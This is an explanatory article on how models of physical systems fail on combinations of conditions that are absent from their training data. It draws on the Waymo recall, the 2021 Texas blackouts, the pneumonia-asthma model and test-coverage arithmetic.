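# Out-of-distribution combinations: why historical data miss conditions that physical systems later meet

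## What an out-of-distribution combination is

An out-of-distribution combination is a set of conditions that are each common in a model's training data but never, or almost never, appear there together. It is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the probabilities of cases in the training data and in use. It matters most where models run physical equipment, such as vehicles, factories, power grids and hospital devices. Engineers build those models from past records, and many combinations of ordinary conditions have not happened yet or happened when nobody was recording.

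One example is a robotaxi crash on 8 May 2026. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one of them signalled a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to stop. The car obeyed, but vehicles crossing in front of it then hid the officer for a moment. With no traffic in its way as far as its sensors could tell, it set off and struck a vehicle that a large obstruction had hidden. This account comes from the car-news website AutoSpies, which retells the recall report (26E087) that Waymo filed in November with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The recall apparently covered Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had already finished the repair, a software update, on 6 November, The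 Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces what is probably Waymo's own first report of the same crash, though the copy omits the exact day and doesn't mention a hidden officer. The crash happened at ten on a cloudy morning in Austin, Texas. According to this report, the Waymo car entered the intersection after the cross-traffic cleared, then slowed to yield to a car that an officer had directed in from the side. That car's front left made contact with the Waymo's front right. The listed speed is 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury. The form also places the crash within the car's operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the makers intend an automated system to work.

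Each element here is ordinary. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that it is "not all that uncommon" to see an officer directing traffic by hand. Large vehicles often block drivers' views, and a clear intersection is normally what a stopped driver is waiting for. In this combination, the officer's order to stop still applied, but nothing in the car's view showed it.

It is harder to tell how far the training data are to blame. Press accounts of the recall describe what the car did but not what Waymo trained it on, so the missing combination is an inference from the car's behaviour. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers an earlier recall, Waymo wrote that cars might enter freeway construction zones through "failing to recognize the construction zone". That failure could result from almost any gap in the data, or occur without one, so the wording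 would not settle such a question either.

Other explanations are possible. Self-driving cars were already having trouble with hand signals alone. Two months before the crash, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Austin had documented 230 issues with self-driving cars (not only Waymo's) since 2023, including cars ignoring police officers' directions. Alternatively, the software may have had no way to retain an order once the officer was out of sight, a design flaw that more records alone might not fix. AutoSpies writes that the car "apparently forgot", but that is the website's interpretation.

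### Data, models and distributions

Training data are recorded cases, each of which pairs some conditions, $x$, with an outcome, $y$. For example, a case might pair a camera image with what was on the road, or the hour and temperature with the load on a power grid. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function, given $x$, returns something close to the recorded $y$. In a purely learned model, the response to snow or a police officer comes from the recorded cases and the kind of function the engineers chose, not from a rule someone wrote.

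A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible case. Write $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ for the distribution behind the training data and $P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$ for the one the system meets in service. Training pushes down the average error

$$\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\text{error}(x)$$

and this average is where the trouble starts. A case with probability zero in the training data adds nothing to the sum, however badly the model handles it. A one-in-a-million case adds next to nothing. A low average error is therefore compatible with any behaviour at all on the cases that the data leave out.

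One can split a joint distribution in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and statisticians name the common kinds of shift after the part that moves. In covariate shift the conditions change in frequency while their relation to the outcome holds:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x)\neq P_{\text{use}}(x),\qquad P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)$$

In label shift the outcomes change in frequency, but each outcome still looks the way it did:

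$$P_{\text{train}}(y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(y),\qquad P_{\text{train}}(x\mid y)=P_{\text{use}}(x\mid y)$$

In concept shift the relation itself changes, so that the same conditions call for a different answer:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\neq P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)$$

Some invented examples:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | A heatwave makes hot motors more common; a motor at a given temperature is as likely to fail as before | A bad batch triples the share of faulty welds; a faulty weld looks the same on camera | A supplier changes the alloy, and welds that look sound are now weak |
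| Grid | Very hot afternoons become more frequent; demand at each temperature stays put | Old transformers fail more often; each failure leaves the same trace in the readings | Households install solar panels, and a sunny noon now goes with low demand |
| Vehicle | A fleet expands to a rainier city; the right response to a wet road is the same | Near a school, more of the pedestrians are children; a child looks the same | A new law makes cars yield at a sign where they used to have priority |
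| Hospital | Older patients arrive; the risk at each age is the same | Influenza season begins; influenza causes its usual symptoms | A new drug comes in, and the same blood values now go with better survival |

Label shift can change what a positive test result means even when the test itself stays the same. Suppose a test flags 90% of the patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. When 5% of patients have the disease, about 32% of the flagged patients are ill; when 20% have it, about 69% are. A hospital that knows the new share of patients with the disease can correct for this with a simple calculation.

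Mild covariate shift also has a standard correction. If wet roads make up 10% of the records but 40% of the driving in service, engineers can match the 40% share by counting each wet record as four during training and each dry record as two-thirds of one. In general, they give each record the weight $P_{\text{use}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$. Reweighting works only within the support of the training data, the set of cases that have some chance of appearing in those data ($P_{\text{train}}(x)>0$), because there are no records outside the support to weight.

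### Three ways for a case to be new

A factor is one aspect of the conditions a system works in, such as weather, time of day, load or patient age, and each factor takes several values. Suppose a company has records of 10,000 drives and sorts them by two factors:

| | Dry | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Night | 3,000 | 0 |

The model's training data include many drives at night and a fair number in snow, but none in snow at night. Of the 10,000 drives, 30% are at night and 10% are in snow, so about 300 should be on snowy nights if light and weather were unrelated. Chance therefore does not explain the gap. Perhaps the company kept its cars parked on snowy nights.

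A drive in fog would need a new column because fog is a new value of one factor, so $P_{\text{train}}(f_i)=0$ for the value $f_i$ of some factor $i$. A drive on a snowy night falls in the empty cell. It is a new combination, with $P_{\text{train}}(f_i)>0$ for every factor but $P_{\text{train}}(f_1,\dots,f_k)\approx 0$ for all of them jointly. The sign is $\approx$ because an archive is a finite sample, and a case can lie inside the support without ever having been recorded. The model has no example whether the joint probability is zero or just small. If the company fits different headlights, every drive on a dry night still falls in a well-filled cell, but what the 3,000 records show about how far the cameras see no longer holds. This change in the relation between conditions and outcome is concept shift, whereas fog and snowy nights are covariate shift into conditions the data don't cover.

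The distinction matters because a check that catches one kind of novelty can miss another. Software that compares each factor with a list of known values will flag fog as new but miss a snowy night, because night and snow are both on the list. Even a check on combinations can miss a changed relation, because nothing in $x$ looks unusual.

What can a model do in the empty cell? Suppose its cameras pick out a pedestrian at 80 metres on a dry day, 50 on a dry night and 60 on a snowy day. Write the detection distance as

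$$y = a + b\cdot\text{night} + c\cdot\text{snow} + d\cdot\text{night}\cdot\text{snow}$$

where "night" and "snow" are each 1 or 0. The three filled cells fix $a=80$, $b=-30$ and $c=-20$. The number $d$ comes into play only on snowy nights, so the records fit equally well whatever $d$ is. With $d=0$ the losses simply add up and the answer is 30 metres. If night and snow each cut the distance by a fixed proportion, it is 37.5. If headlights glare off the falling flakes, it might be 15. A car at 30 km/h on packed snow needs roughly 18 metres to stop (taking a friction coefficient of 0.2), before any reaction time, so the choice of $d$ can decide whether the car stops short of the pedestrian. And the data do not make that choice. It comes from the form of the function, or from something the engineers know about light and snow.

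Compositional generalisation is the name for getting such cases right: correct behaviour on new combinations of factor values that the model learned separately.

Real events don't sort into these kinds as neatly as the table suggests, because the kind of novelty depends partly on what the engineers count as a condition. In the Waymo crash, if $x$ is only what the cameras show at this instant, a clear intersection presumably went with "go" in nearly all the records but with "stay" on 8 May, which looks like a changed relation. If $x$ also includes the last ten seconds, including the officer's order, the relation never changed and the case is a new combination of familiar values. The choice matters because wider data can fill an empty cell, but no amount of data will help a model whose input lacks the deciding fact.

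### Why physical systems are different

Every kind of shift described above also affects models that only handle text. But a bad sentence usually sits on a screen until a reader acts on it, and the reader may notice the mistake. Software agents that carry out commands have less of this protection. A controller produces a movement or a current, often with little time for review. At 8 mph, for example, a car covers about 3.6 metres every second. Each action also changes the conditions the system operates in next, so one mistake can lead to conditions even less like those in the records.

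Physical conditions also vary continuously. Snow can have any depth and a wide range of temperatures, whereas a text model works with a finite vocabulary, even though the possible sentences are practically endless. The "snow" column above groups slush at the freezing point with dry powder at −15 °C, so a company that counts its snowy days as covered may have records only of slush. People decide where to draw the lines between cells, and a cell can count as covered when the data include only some of the conditions in it.

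Some actions by physical systems cannot be undone. A chatbot user can ask for another answer, but a car cannot reverse its entry into an intersection, and a nurse cannot take back a dose that a pump has delivered. This makes it risky to explore the combinations missing from the historical data by trial and error, which would otherwise be the way to fill those gaps.

### Three views and four questions

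Engineers and researchers disagree about what to do. Some want to cover more conditions by collecting wider data, simulating what the records lack, training larger models, and relying on compositional generalisation for the rest. Others rely more on a monitor, a component that scores how unlike the training data the current situation is during operation. A more cautious group would limit operation to conditions the designers can vouch for, build known physics into the model, and keep a fallback, which is what a system does once it can no longer rely on its model, such as stopping, using a simpler controller, or asking a person. Companies mix these approaches. Rivers reports that Waymo responded to the hand-signal crash with new software, but responded to a run of closed-lane incidents, the subject of another recall filed the same day, by taking its cars off freeways for now.

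The views part on four questions.

If learning each condition separately generally prepares a model for combinations of them, the unknown $d$ in the snow example stops being a problem as models improve, and the case for wider data is strong. Otherwise, someone has to collect data on the missing combinations or keep the system from operating in them.

Monitors may not catch the novelty that causes harm. In the Austin crash, each thing in view may well have looked familiar. A monitor sensitive enough to react to the combination might also have a high false-alarm rate (the share of normal situations it flags as novel), and a robotaxi that stops for every false alarm is itself a hazard.

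A fallback that works for one system may not be safe when many systems meet the same unfamiliar conditions at once. One car that pulls over only delays its passengers. But a storm can cause several rare conditions at once across a whole city, and an entire fleet may then need to stop or ask for human help within the same few minutes.

In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson called the two recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology. Hogan also expects the cars to improve "recall by recall", much as human drivers learn from odd situations by meeting them. Correcting each surprise will leave fewer of them if the corrections come faster than new roads, new cities and new equipment create more.

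## Why historical records leave combinations out

In the snowy-night example, one decision to keep the cars parked left one cell empty in a table of four. Real archives have millions of cells, and most of the empty ones can be explained without such a decision. There may be too many cells to fill, the conditions may be rare, or the event that would bring them together may not have happened yet. Sometimes people worked hard to prevent a combination, or the equipment changed after the recording ended. Supporters of wider data, monitors and limited operation all accept these causes to some degree, and disagree mostly about how well additional data can make up for them.

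### More combinations than records

Suppose ten factors matter and each takes five values. They combine in $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ ways. If a company has a million records and every combination is equally likely, the share of combinations it has never recorded is about

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{9{,}765{,}625}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-0.102}\approx 0.90$$

An engineer who checked this archive two factors at a time would find nothing wrong, because every pair of values appears about 40,000 times. The gaps open only when the check takes in eight factors or more:

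| Factors checked together | Possible combinations | Average records of each | Share never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 40,000 | 0% |
| 4 | 625 | 1,600 | 0% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 64 | 0% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.1 | 90% |

Getting the unrecorded share down to 1% would take about 45 million records. An eleventh factor with five values would raise that to 225 million.

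The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term "curse of dimensionality" for this kind of growth, as Liu and Feng (2022) recount in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Suppose engineers know only that a function of $d$ variables cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Approximating it to within an error $\epsilon$ then takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ measurements, which is $5^{10}$ again when $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.2$. But engineers often know more than this, or the data have more structure. Liu and Feng credit deep learning with great progress against the curse, partly because neural networks can compress many variables into a few that matter.

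The 90% figure counts empty cells, which are not necessarily dangerous. For example, a car should brake for a pedestrian on any day of the week. If the right response never depended on more than three factors at once, a million records would be ample, since every triple of values appears about 8,000 times. The count alone isn't enough to tell whether that is true.

Equal probabilities are also unrealistic. Suppose instead that each factor has one common value, with a probability of 80%, and four rare ones at 5% each. The records now pile up on the common combinations, and a million of them contain only about 83,000 different combinations, under 1% of the total. Yet the missing ones are so improbable that only about 5% of new cases fall into any of them. The company could truthfully advertise an archive that covers 95% of driving, and a critic could truthfully reply that it lacks 99% of the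 combinations. (With real records nobody knows the probabilities, so estimating how much remains unseen is a statistical problem of its own.)

### Rare conditions and rare failures

Three independent conditions that each occur in 1% of records occur together, on average, in one record in a million ($0.01^3$). An archive of a million records has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A company needs about three million records to have a 95% chance of at least one.

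The same arithmetic determines how long a company must operate before an absence of accidents means much. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If $R$ is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence $C$ is

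$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

American traffic in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, so the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take some 400 years.

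Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could demonstrate safety this way before putting its cars on sale. Robotaxi fleets have since outgrown the one in their example. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's safety data cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. Waymo says it now drives over 4 million miles a week, which would add up to 275 million in about 16 months. However, the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. Quartz also reports that Waymo had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had on the same routes, which is a strong result but doesn't show that there were no deaths. Under the version of the formula that allows for failures, a single death raises the required distance to roughly 435 million miles. Driving 8.8 billion miles would still take Waymo more than 40 years at its current pace.

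The formula also treats all miles alike, which is a further problem for combinations. Suppose a combination makes up one mile in a million, and a car kills someone in one of every thousand such miles, about 90,000 times the human average. In 275 million miles, the fleet would meet the combination about 275 times and have a 76% chance of causing no deaths in it. A fleet could therefore pass RAND's test and still be lethal in conditions it meets every few days.

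Companies that test such systems run into the same problem. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, writes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that failures lie in "unusual combinations of initial conditions, sensor noise, or environmental states". In one of its simulations of a car braking behind another, the failures clustered in a small region at the edge of the conditions that a simplified model had marked as safe. Tests drawn at random from normal driving would mostly miss that region, so a company could spend nearly all its testing budget on uneventful runs.

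### The curse of rarity

Rare cases are hard to learn from even when the records contain some. During training, each record yields a gradient, which is a direction and size of change for every adjustable number in the model. The training program averages the gradients over a batch of records and adjusts the numbers accordingly. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the few gradients from dangerous situations are obscured by the many from ordinary ones, and they prove a theorem about the size of this effect.

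Call the normal records $A$ and the safety-critical ones $B$, and let $Y$ be the gradient from a random record for one adjustable number. The rarity of the critical records is $r=-\log_{10}P(B)$, so one in a million means $r=6$. Now compare two ways to estimate the average gradient, $\mu$. The ordinary way averages $Y$ over all the records in the batch. The other replaces $Y$ by zero for every normal record and then averages. The theorem has two assumptions:

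$$E[Y\cdot 1_A]=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[Y^2\cdot 1_B]=E[Y^2]\,P(B)$$

Here $1_A$ equals 1 for a normal record and 0 otherwise, and $1_B$ does the same for critical records. The equation on the left means that the gradients from normal records cancel out on average. The one on the right means that squared gradients are, on average, as large for normal records as for critical ones. Under these assumptions both estimates are correct on average, but their variances differ:

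$$\text{Var}_{\text{ordinary}}\;\geq\;10^{\,r}\cdot\text{Var}_{\text{critical only}}$$

Since the normal gradients cancel, replacing them with zeros leaves the average at $\mu$. For a single record, the critical-only variance is $E[Y^2\cdot 1_B]-\mu^2$, which equals $P(B)\,E[Y^2]-\mu^2$ by the assumption on the right. Because $P(B)$ is at most 1, this is no larger than $P(B)\,(E[Y^2]-\mu^2)$. Since $P(B)=10^{-r}$, the critical-only variance is at most $10^{-r}$ times the ordinary variance, $E[Y^2]-\mu^2$.

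In a simple example, every critical record pushes a number in the model up by 1, and every normal record pushes it up or down by 1 with equal probability. Both assumptions then hold exactly. If one record in a million is critical, the average push is 0.000001, while individual pushes have a standard deviation of about 1. The average over $n$ records has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes a trillion records to reduce the error to the size of the average push. If the pushes from normal records are set to zero, a million records are enough, and only about one of those is critical.

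The theorem fixes only the ratio between the ordinary variance and the critical-only variance, so on its own it does not quite establish Liu and Feng's conclusion that the variance of the gradient "could increase exponentially" with rarity. In the toy case, the ordinary variance stays close to 1 however rare the critical records become, while the critical-only variance shrinks. Liu and Feng allow for this in a remark that the ordinary variance grows as $10^r$ provided that the critical-only variance does not fall exponentially. In the toy case, the noise grows relative to the signal, which slows training. Their 2022 version also makes this point.

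The assumptions may fail in ordinary training. In Liu and Feng's example, a model controls the surrounding traffic in a simulation and learns to provoke dangerous situations for a self-driving car. Normal gradients cancel in this task because quiet traffic contains nothing useful for provoking danger. But a model learning to drive from scratch can learn a lot from quiet traffic, so early in training its normal gradients will mostly point the same way.

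Liu and Feng expect the squared gradients from normal and critical cases to be about equally large at the start of training, when the model's parameters are random. As the model learns to handle normal cases well, their gradients shrink and those from critical cases stand out. In the extreme case where normal records produce no gradient at all, the two estimates are identical and the factor of $10^r$ disappears. For a model learning to drive, the squared gradients are therefore most likely to match at the start of training, when the normal gradients are least likely to cancel.

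Liu and Feng note that neither assumption has to hold exactly, and that it is enough for the average gradient over normal cases to be close to zero. That seems fair, and noisy data could keep individual gradients large even late in training. Still, the penalty in a real training run could be anywhere from nothing to $10^r$, and the theorem does not narrow that range. Whatever the penalty, critical cases remain scarce. If one record in a million is critical, only about one in a thousand batches of a thousand records will contain such a case.

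Two of their other observations don't depend on the theorem. The first is that normal cases in driving often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data handle ratios of up to about a thousand. The second is that the problem gets worse as cars get safer, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from. For this reason, near misses have to count as critical records, and training on them is one of the main remedies that supporters of wider data propose.

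### Conditions with a common cause

The one-in-a-million figure assumed that the three conditions have nothing to do with each other. Suppose instead that a storm is under way in one record out of a thousand, and that a storm raises the chance of each condition from 1% to 50%. The probability of all three together becomes

$$0.001\times 0.5^3+0.999\times 0.01^3\approx 0.000126$$

This is roughly 125 times the earlier figure. Each condition becomes only slightly more common, going from 1% to 1.05%, and any two of them coincide about 3.5 times as often as before. Someone who studied the conditions one by one would therefore see almost no trace of the storm, and even studying them in pairs would show a link too weak to suggest a factor of 125.

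With a common cause, a million records should contain about 126 cases of the combination instead of one, but the cases come in clumps. One hour in a thousand is about 88 hours in ten years, which could be a single storm of less than four days. If such storms arrive about once a decade, a five-year archive has a 60% chance of containing none, even though it holds 43,800 hourly records. Whether an archive includes the combination therefore depends on how many storms it covers, which may well be zero or one.

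The Texas blackouts of February 2021 had this structure. They were a failure of planning from past data, not of machine learning, but the planners faced the same gap in their records that a model would have faced. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, examined how ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, had prepared for the winter. ERCOT had published an assessment in November 2020 that set its generating capacity against several scenarios. King, Rhodes and colleagues (2021), in *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts*, a University of Texas study, compared those scenarios with the worst hour of the storm. All figures are in megawatts, and thermal plants are those that run on gas, coal, nuclear fuel or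 biomass:

| | Expected winter peak | ERCOT's most extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 57,699 | 67,208 | 76,819 (estimate of demand without blackouts) |
| Unplanned outages at thermal plants | 4,542 | 9,879 | over 26,200 |
| Spare capacity | 16,198 | 1,352 | −28,345 |

The most extreme scenario in ERCOT's assessment combined very high demand with very high plant outages, but kept wind power at its expected level of 7,070 MW. ERCOT used its figure for very low wind, 1,791 MW, in a separate scenario, so no scenario combined all three conditions. FERC and NERC later combined them using ERCOT's own figures and calculated a shortage of 3,927 MW.

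The shortage in the missing scenario, however, is only about a seventh of the real one. Most of the difference came from how extreme the individual conditions were. Demand was about 9,600 MW above ERCOT's extreme figure, and unplanned thermal outages were more than two and a half times the assumed worst case. Wind output averaged about 3,100 MW during the three days of blackouts and fell to around 500 MW at one point. In terms of the snow example, Texas faced an unrecorded combination and several unrecorded values at once.

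Relying on past data also led the planners to misjudge the sizes of peak demand and plant outages. ERCOT and the operators of the neighbouring grids that the inquiry examined each based both their expected peak and their extreme peak on the same historical sample. In the southern states, such a sample consists mostly of mild winters. It contains very few days cold enough for electric resistance heaters to switch on across the region, when demand climbs steeply. ERCOT estimated typical plant outages by averaging those of the three preceding winters.

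MISO, another grid operator, whose territory includes a southern region next to Texas, did combine extreme demand with low generation in its winter assessment, and forecast a deficit of 5,591 MW across its whole grid. But it derived the uncertainty in winter demand from its summer peaks over the past 30 years. Summers in MISO's southern region are reliably hot and humid, so summer peaks there vary little, and the "extreme" winter forecast for the region was only 3.9% above the expected one.

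The storm linked high demand for power to failures in its supply. Cold raised demand for heating, froze equipment at power plants and coated wind turbines in ice. It also froze gas wells, and icy roads kept crews from reaching them. Gas production in Texas fell by 70% from its January average, which left many gas-fired plants short of fuel. The blackouts that ERCOT ordered to save the grid cut power to some gas facilities, because most of those the inquiry surveyed were not protected as critical users. King and colleagues found that 67 sites in the fuel supply chain had even signed up for a programme that would cut their power in an emergency. The blackouts worsened the fuel shortage but didn't start it. According to FERC and NERC, 60% of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems already had them before the first deliberate blackout.

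The 2021 cold set no temperature record in many parts of Texas, King and colleagues write, and winter storms had already forced blackouts there in 1989 and 2011. The 2011 storm was the right kind of event for planners to study, but gas production in Texas fell by only 22% that year. Planners can learn from one earlier storm that several things fail together without learning how badly they can fail. In 2021 more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 died. FERC and NERC recommend that winter assessments include scenarios in which harmful conditions occur simultaneously, such as low wind with freezing rain or snow.

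### Records of a system under control

Some combinations are missing from historical records because people prevent them. Suppose the operators of a chemical reactor cut the feed whenever the temperature passes 180 °C. The logs will then contain no hour at 190 °C with the feed at full flow, however many years they cover. They will contain hot hours followed by cooling, and a model could wrongly learn from these that a hot reactor cools down on its own. The logs record the combined behavior of the reactor and its operators, so they don't show how the reactor would behave if the operators acted differently.

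The best-known case comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why this pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Patients with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

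Some invented numbers show how the error arises. Suppose 11% of all the patients die. Of every 100 patients with asthma, 95 go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 5 go home, where 30% die. The death rate for asthma patients as a group is then about 6%, so a model predicts that they are at lower risk than the average patient. If a hospital trusted the model and sent them home, their death rate would be 30%.

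Almost none of the records combine asthma with ordinary care. The model could not detect this gap because its 46 features covered each patient's medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment that followed. As in the Waymo crash, the kind of novelty depends on what counts as a condition. If treatment counts, an asthma patient sent home is a new combination; otherwise, the patient resembles those in the records, but the relation between asthma and death has changed.

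Ordinary testing does not catch the problem, because the test patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients. In his 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana points out that learning such patterns is what earns a model a high accuracy score. He adds that the model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before it can guide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients die under the care they already get, while a doctor has to decide what care to give.

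The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a common measure of accuracy (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still used logistic regression because, although they knew how to correct for asthma in a neural network, they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

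Their caution seems to have been justified. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from the project (keeping another 4,352 for testing), asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

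More records of the same kind would only make the asthma rule look more certain. A hospital could break the pattern only by varying the treatment, for instance by sending randomly chosen asthma patients home, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical. For much the same reason, chemical plant operators don't let a reactor overheat just to collect data. Of the causes of missing combinations, this need to avoid harm is the hardest to overcome by collecting more data.

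Record-keeping habits can also leave out ordinary cases. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had one between 40 and 120. The hospitals had evidently treated any rate in that range as normal and entered a zero.

### Changes after the recording

Habits like these also change. The pneumonia model rated patients as lower risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney trouble, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone on arrival, the model would lose this clue, even though the patients would be just as ill as before.

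New equipment has a similar effect on a larger scale. If the company in the ten-factor example installs a sixth type of camera, it creates $5^9=1{,}953{,}125$ new combinations, none of which are in the archive. Some of the old records may still be useful if the new camera behaves much like an old one, but the company can't establish that from the records alone.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) listed the weaknesses of the RAND calculation. He wrote that every software update potentially invalidates previous experience, as does every change in the surroundings. If Waymo updated its software every week and each update reset the count, the company would never get beyond about 4 million of the 275 million miles. Most updates presumably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so old miles keep some of their value, but how much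 is hard to say, and the formula has no term for it.

The climate is also changing. FERC and NERC cite a study that links the February 2021 storm to global warming and suggests that such storms are likely to continue. When a grid operator uses past winters to calculate the demand level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded, that 10% applies to the winters in the sample, and the next winter may come from a different distribution.

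Some evidence points the other way. Waymo (2026) reported in its June safety update that its safety performance held up while its operating environment "changed substantially". The company had begun serving airports and merged its service areas around San Francisco. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, its cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark.

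These figures come from Waymo itself, and they suggest that a well-trained system can handle considerable change. However, they are averages and mostly cover the more frequent kinds of crash. A typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance in Atlanta, so even having no such crashes there would be little evidence about the rarest and worst cases.

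## The case for wider data and larger models

Supporters of wider data can cite results like Waymo's in Atlanta, where the cars did well although they had presumably done most of their learning elsewhere. Robotaxi developers and many robot-learning laboratories accept that records leave combinations out, but they don't think the number of missing combinations is a good measure of the problem's size. In their view, a model that has learned the effects of snow and of darkness separately needs only a little more data to handle both together. Engineers can get that data from other people's recordings, drives planned for the purpose, or a simulator. They expect the gap to close as models train on more data, and to close faster with larger models, which retain more of it.

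Part of Liu and Feng's programme reflects this view. They want to train on more rare-event data and build models that generalise and reason better. They also want to make dangerous situations rarer, for instance by combining learned models with formal rules or adding sensors to the road. They expect the most from using all of these together.

### Pretraining on broad data

Pretraining means training a model on a large, varied dataset before training it on any data from its eventual job. For example, the model might be trained to predict the next frame in millions of web videos, which needs no human labels. To do this well, it has to compute intermediate quantities, called features, that are useful in many scenes, such as where an object ends or which way it is moving. Engineers keep these features and train the model further on their own, much smaller dataset, either by slightly adjusting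 all the model's numbers or by adding a small new part that turns features into decisions.

The company in the snow example has no recorded drives on snowy nights, but the web has many videos of such drives. A model pretrained on those videos may produce similar features for a pedestrian in daylight and a pedestrian among lit-up snowflakes. In that case, the videos constrain $d$, the number that the company's own records could not determine.

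Robot-learning laboratories use the same method. They start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of robot arms at work. If the recordings show a robot picking up dry sponges but never a wet one, the robot may still be able to pick up a wet one because the web data include wet sponges.

Human drivers seem to support the argument. They typically need less than a hundred hours of training, as Liu and Feng point out, and they have met very few of the combinations they later handle. Liu and Feng hope that models trained on language and images can bring expectations like a human driver's to a scene, but warn that such models still hallucinate.

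A small model has limited capacity and learns mostly common conditions, while a larger model can also learn unusual ones. But the company's 10,000 drives include no snowy nights, so even a very large model trained only on them has no examples of that combination to learn from. The case for larger models therefore depends on the case for wider data.

The case for wider data and larger models is strongest for cameras, because the web has far more images than records of reactors running at 190 °C with the feed at full flow, or of the Texas grid in the worst storm of the century. Even for cameras, only measurement can show whether the features that large models learn from web images still work when several conditions change at once.

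### Choosing what to collect

A company that cannot record every combination can still record every pair. Suppose it plans test drives with four factors, each with three values. These make $3^4=81$ combinations, but nine drives are enough to bring every two values of different factors together:

| Drive | Light | Weather | Road | Other road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Straight | Car |
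| 2 | Day | Rain | Junction | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Roundabout | Cyclist |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Junction | Cyclist |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Roundabout | Car |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Straight | Pedestrian |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Roundabout | Pedestrian |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Straight | Cyclist |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Junction | Car |

There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has nine pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs to cover. Each drive covers six of them, and the table contains every pair exactly once. Covering every triple of values takes 27 drives.

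The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. The archive with ten factors of five values each had 9,765,625 possible combinations. It has 120 ways to choose three factors and 125 triples of values for each, or 15,000 triples in all. A drive with randomly chosen values contains any given triple with probability 1/125, so after $n$ such drives the expected number of missing triples is

$$15{,}000\left(1-\frac{1}{125}\right)^n$$

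The average number of missing triples falls below one at about 1,200 drives, so at least one set of that size must contain every triple. Careful design can produce a smaller set that does the same.

Software testers have used such covering tables for decades. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied reports of software failures and found that one or two factors triggered most of them and that none needed more than six. By the same calculation as above, about 235,000 tests would cover every group of six among the ten factors, which is a lot to drive but manageable in a simulator.

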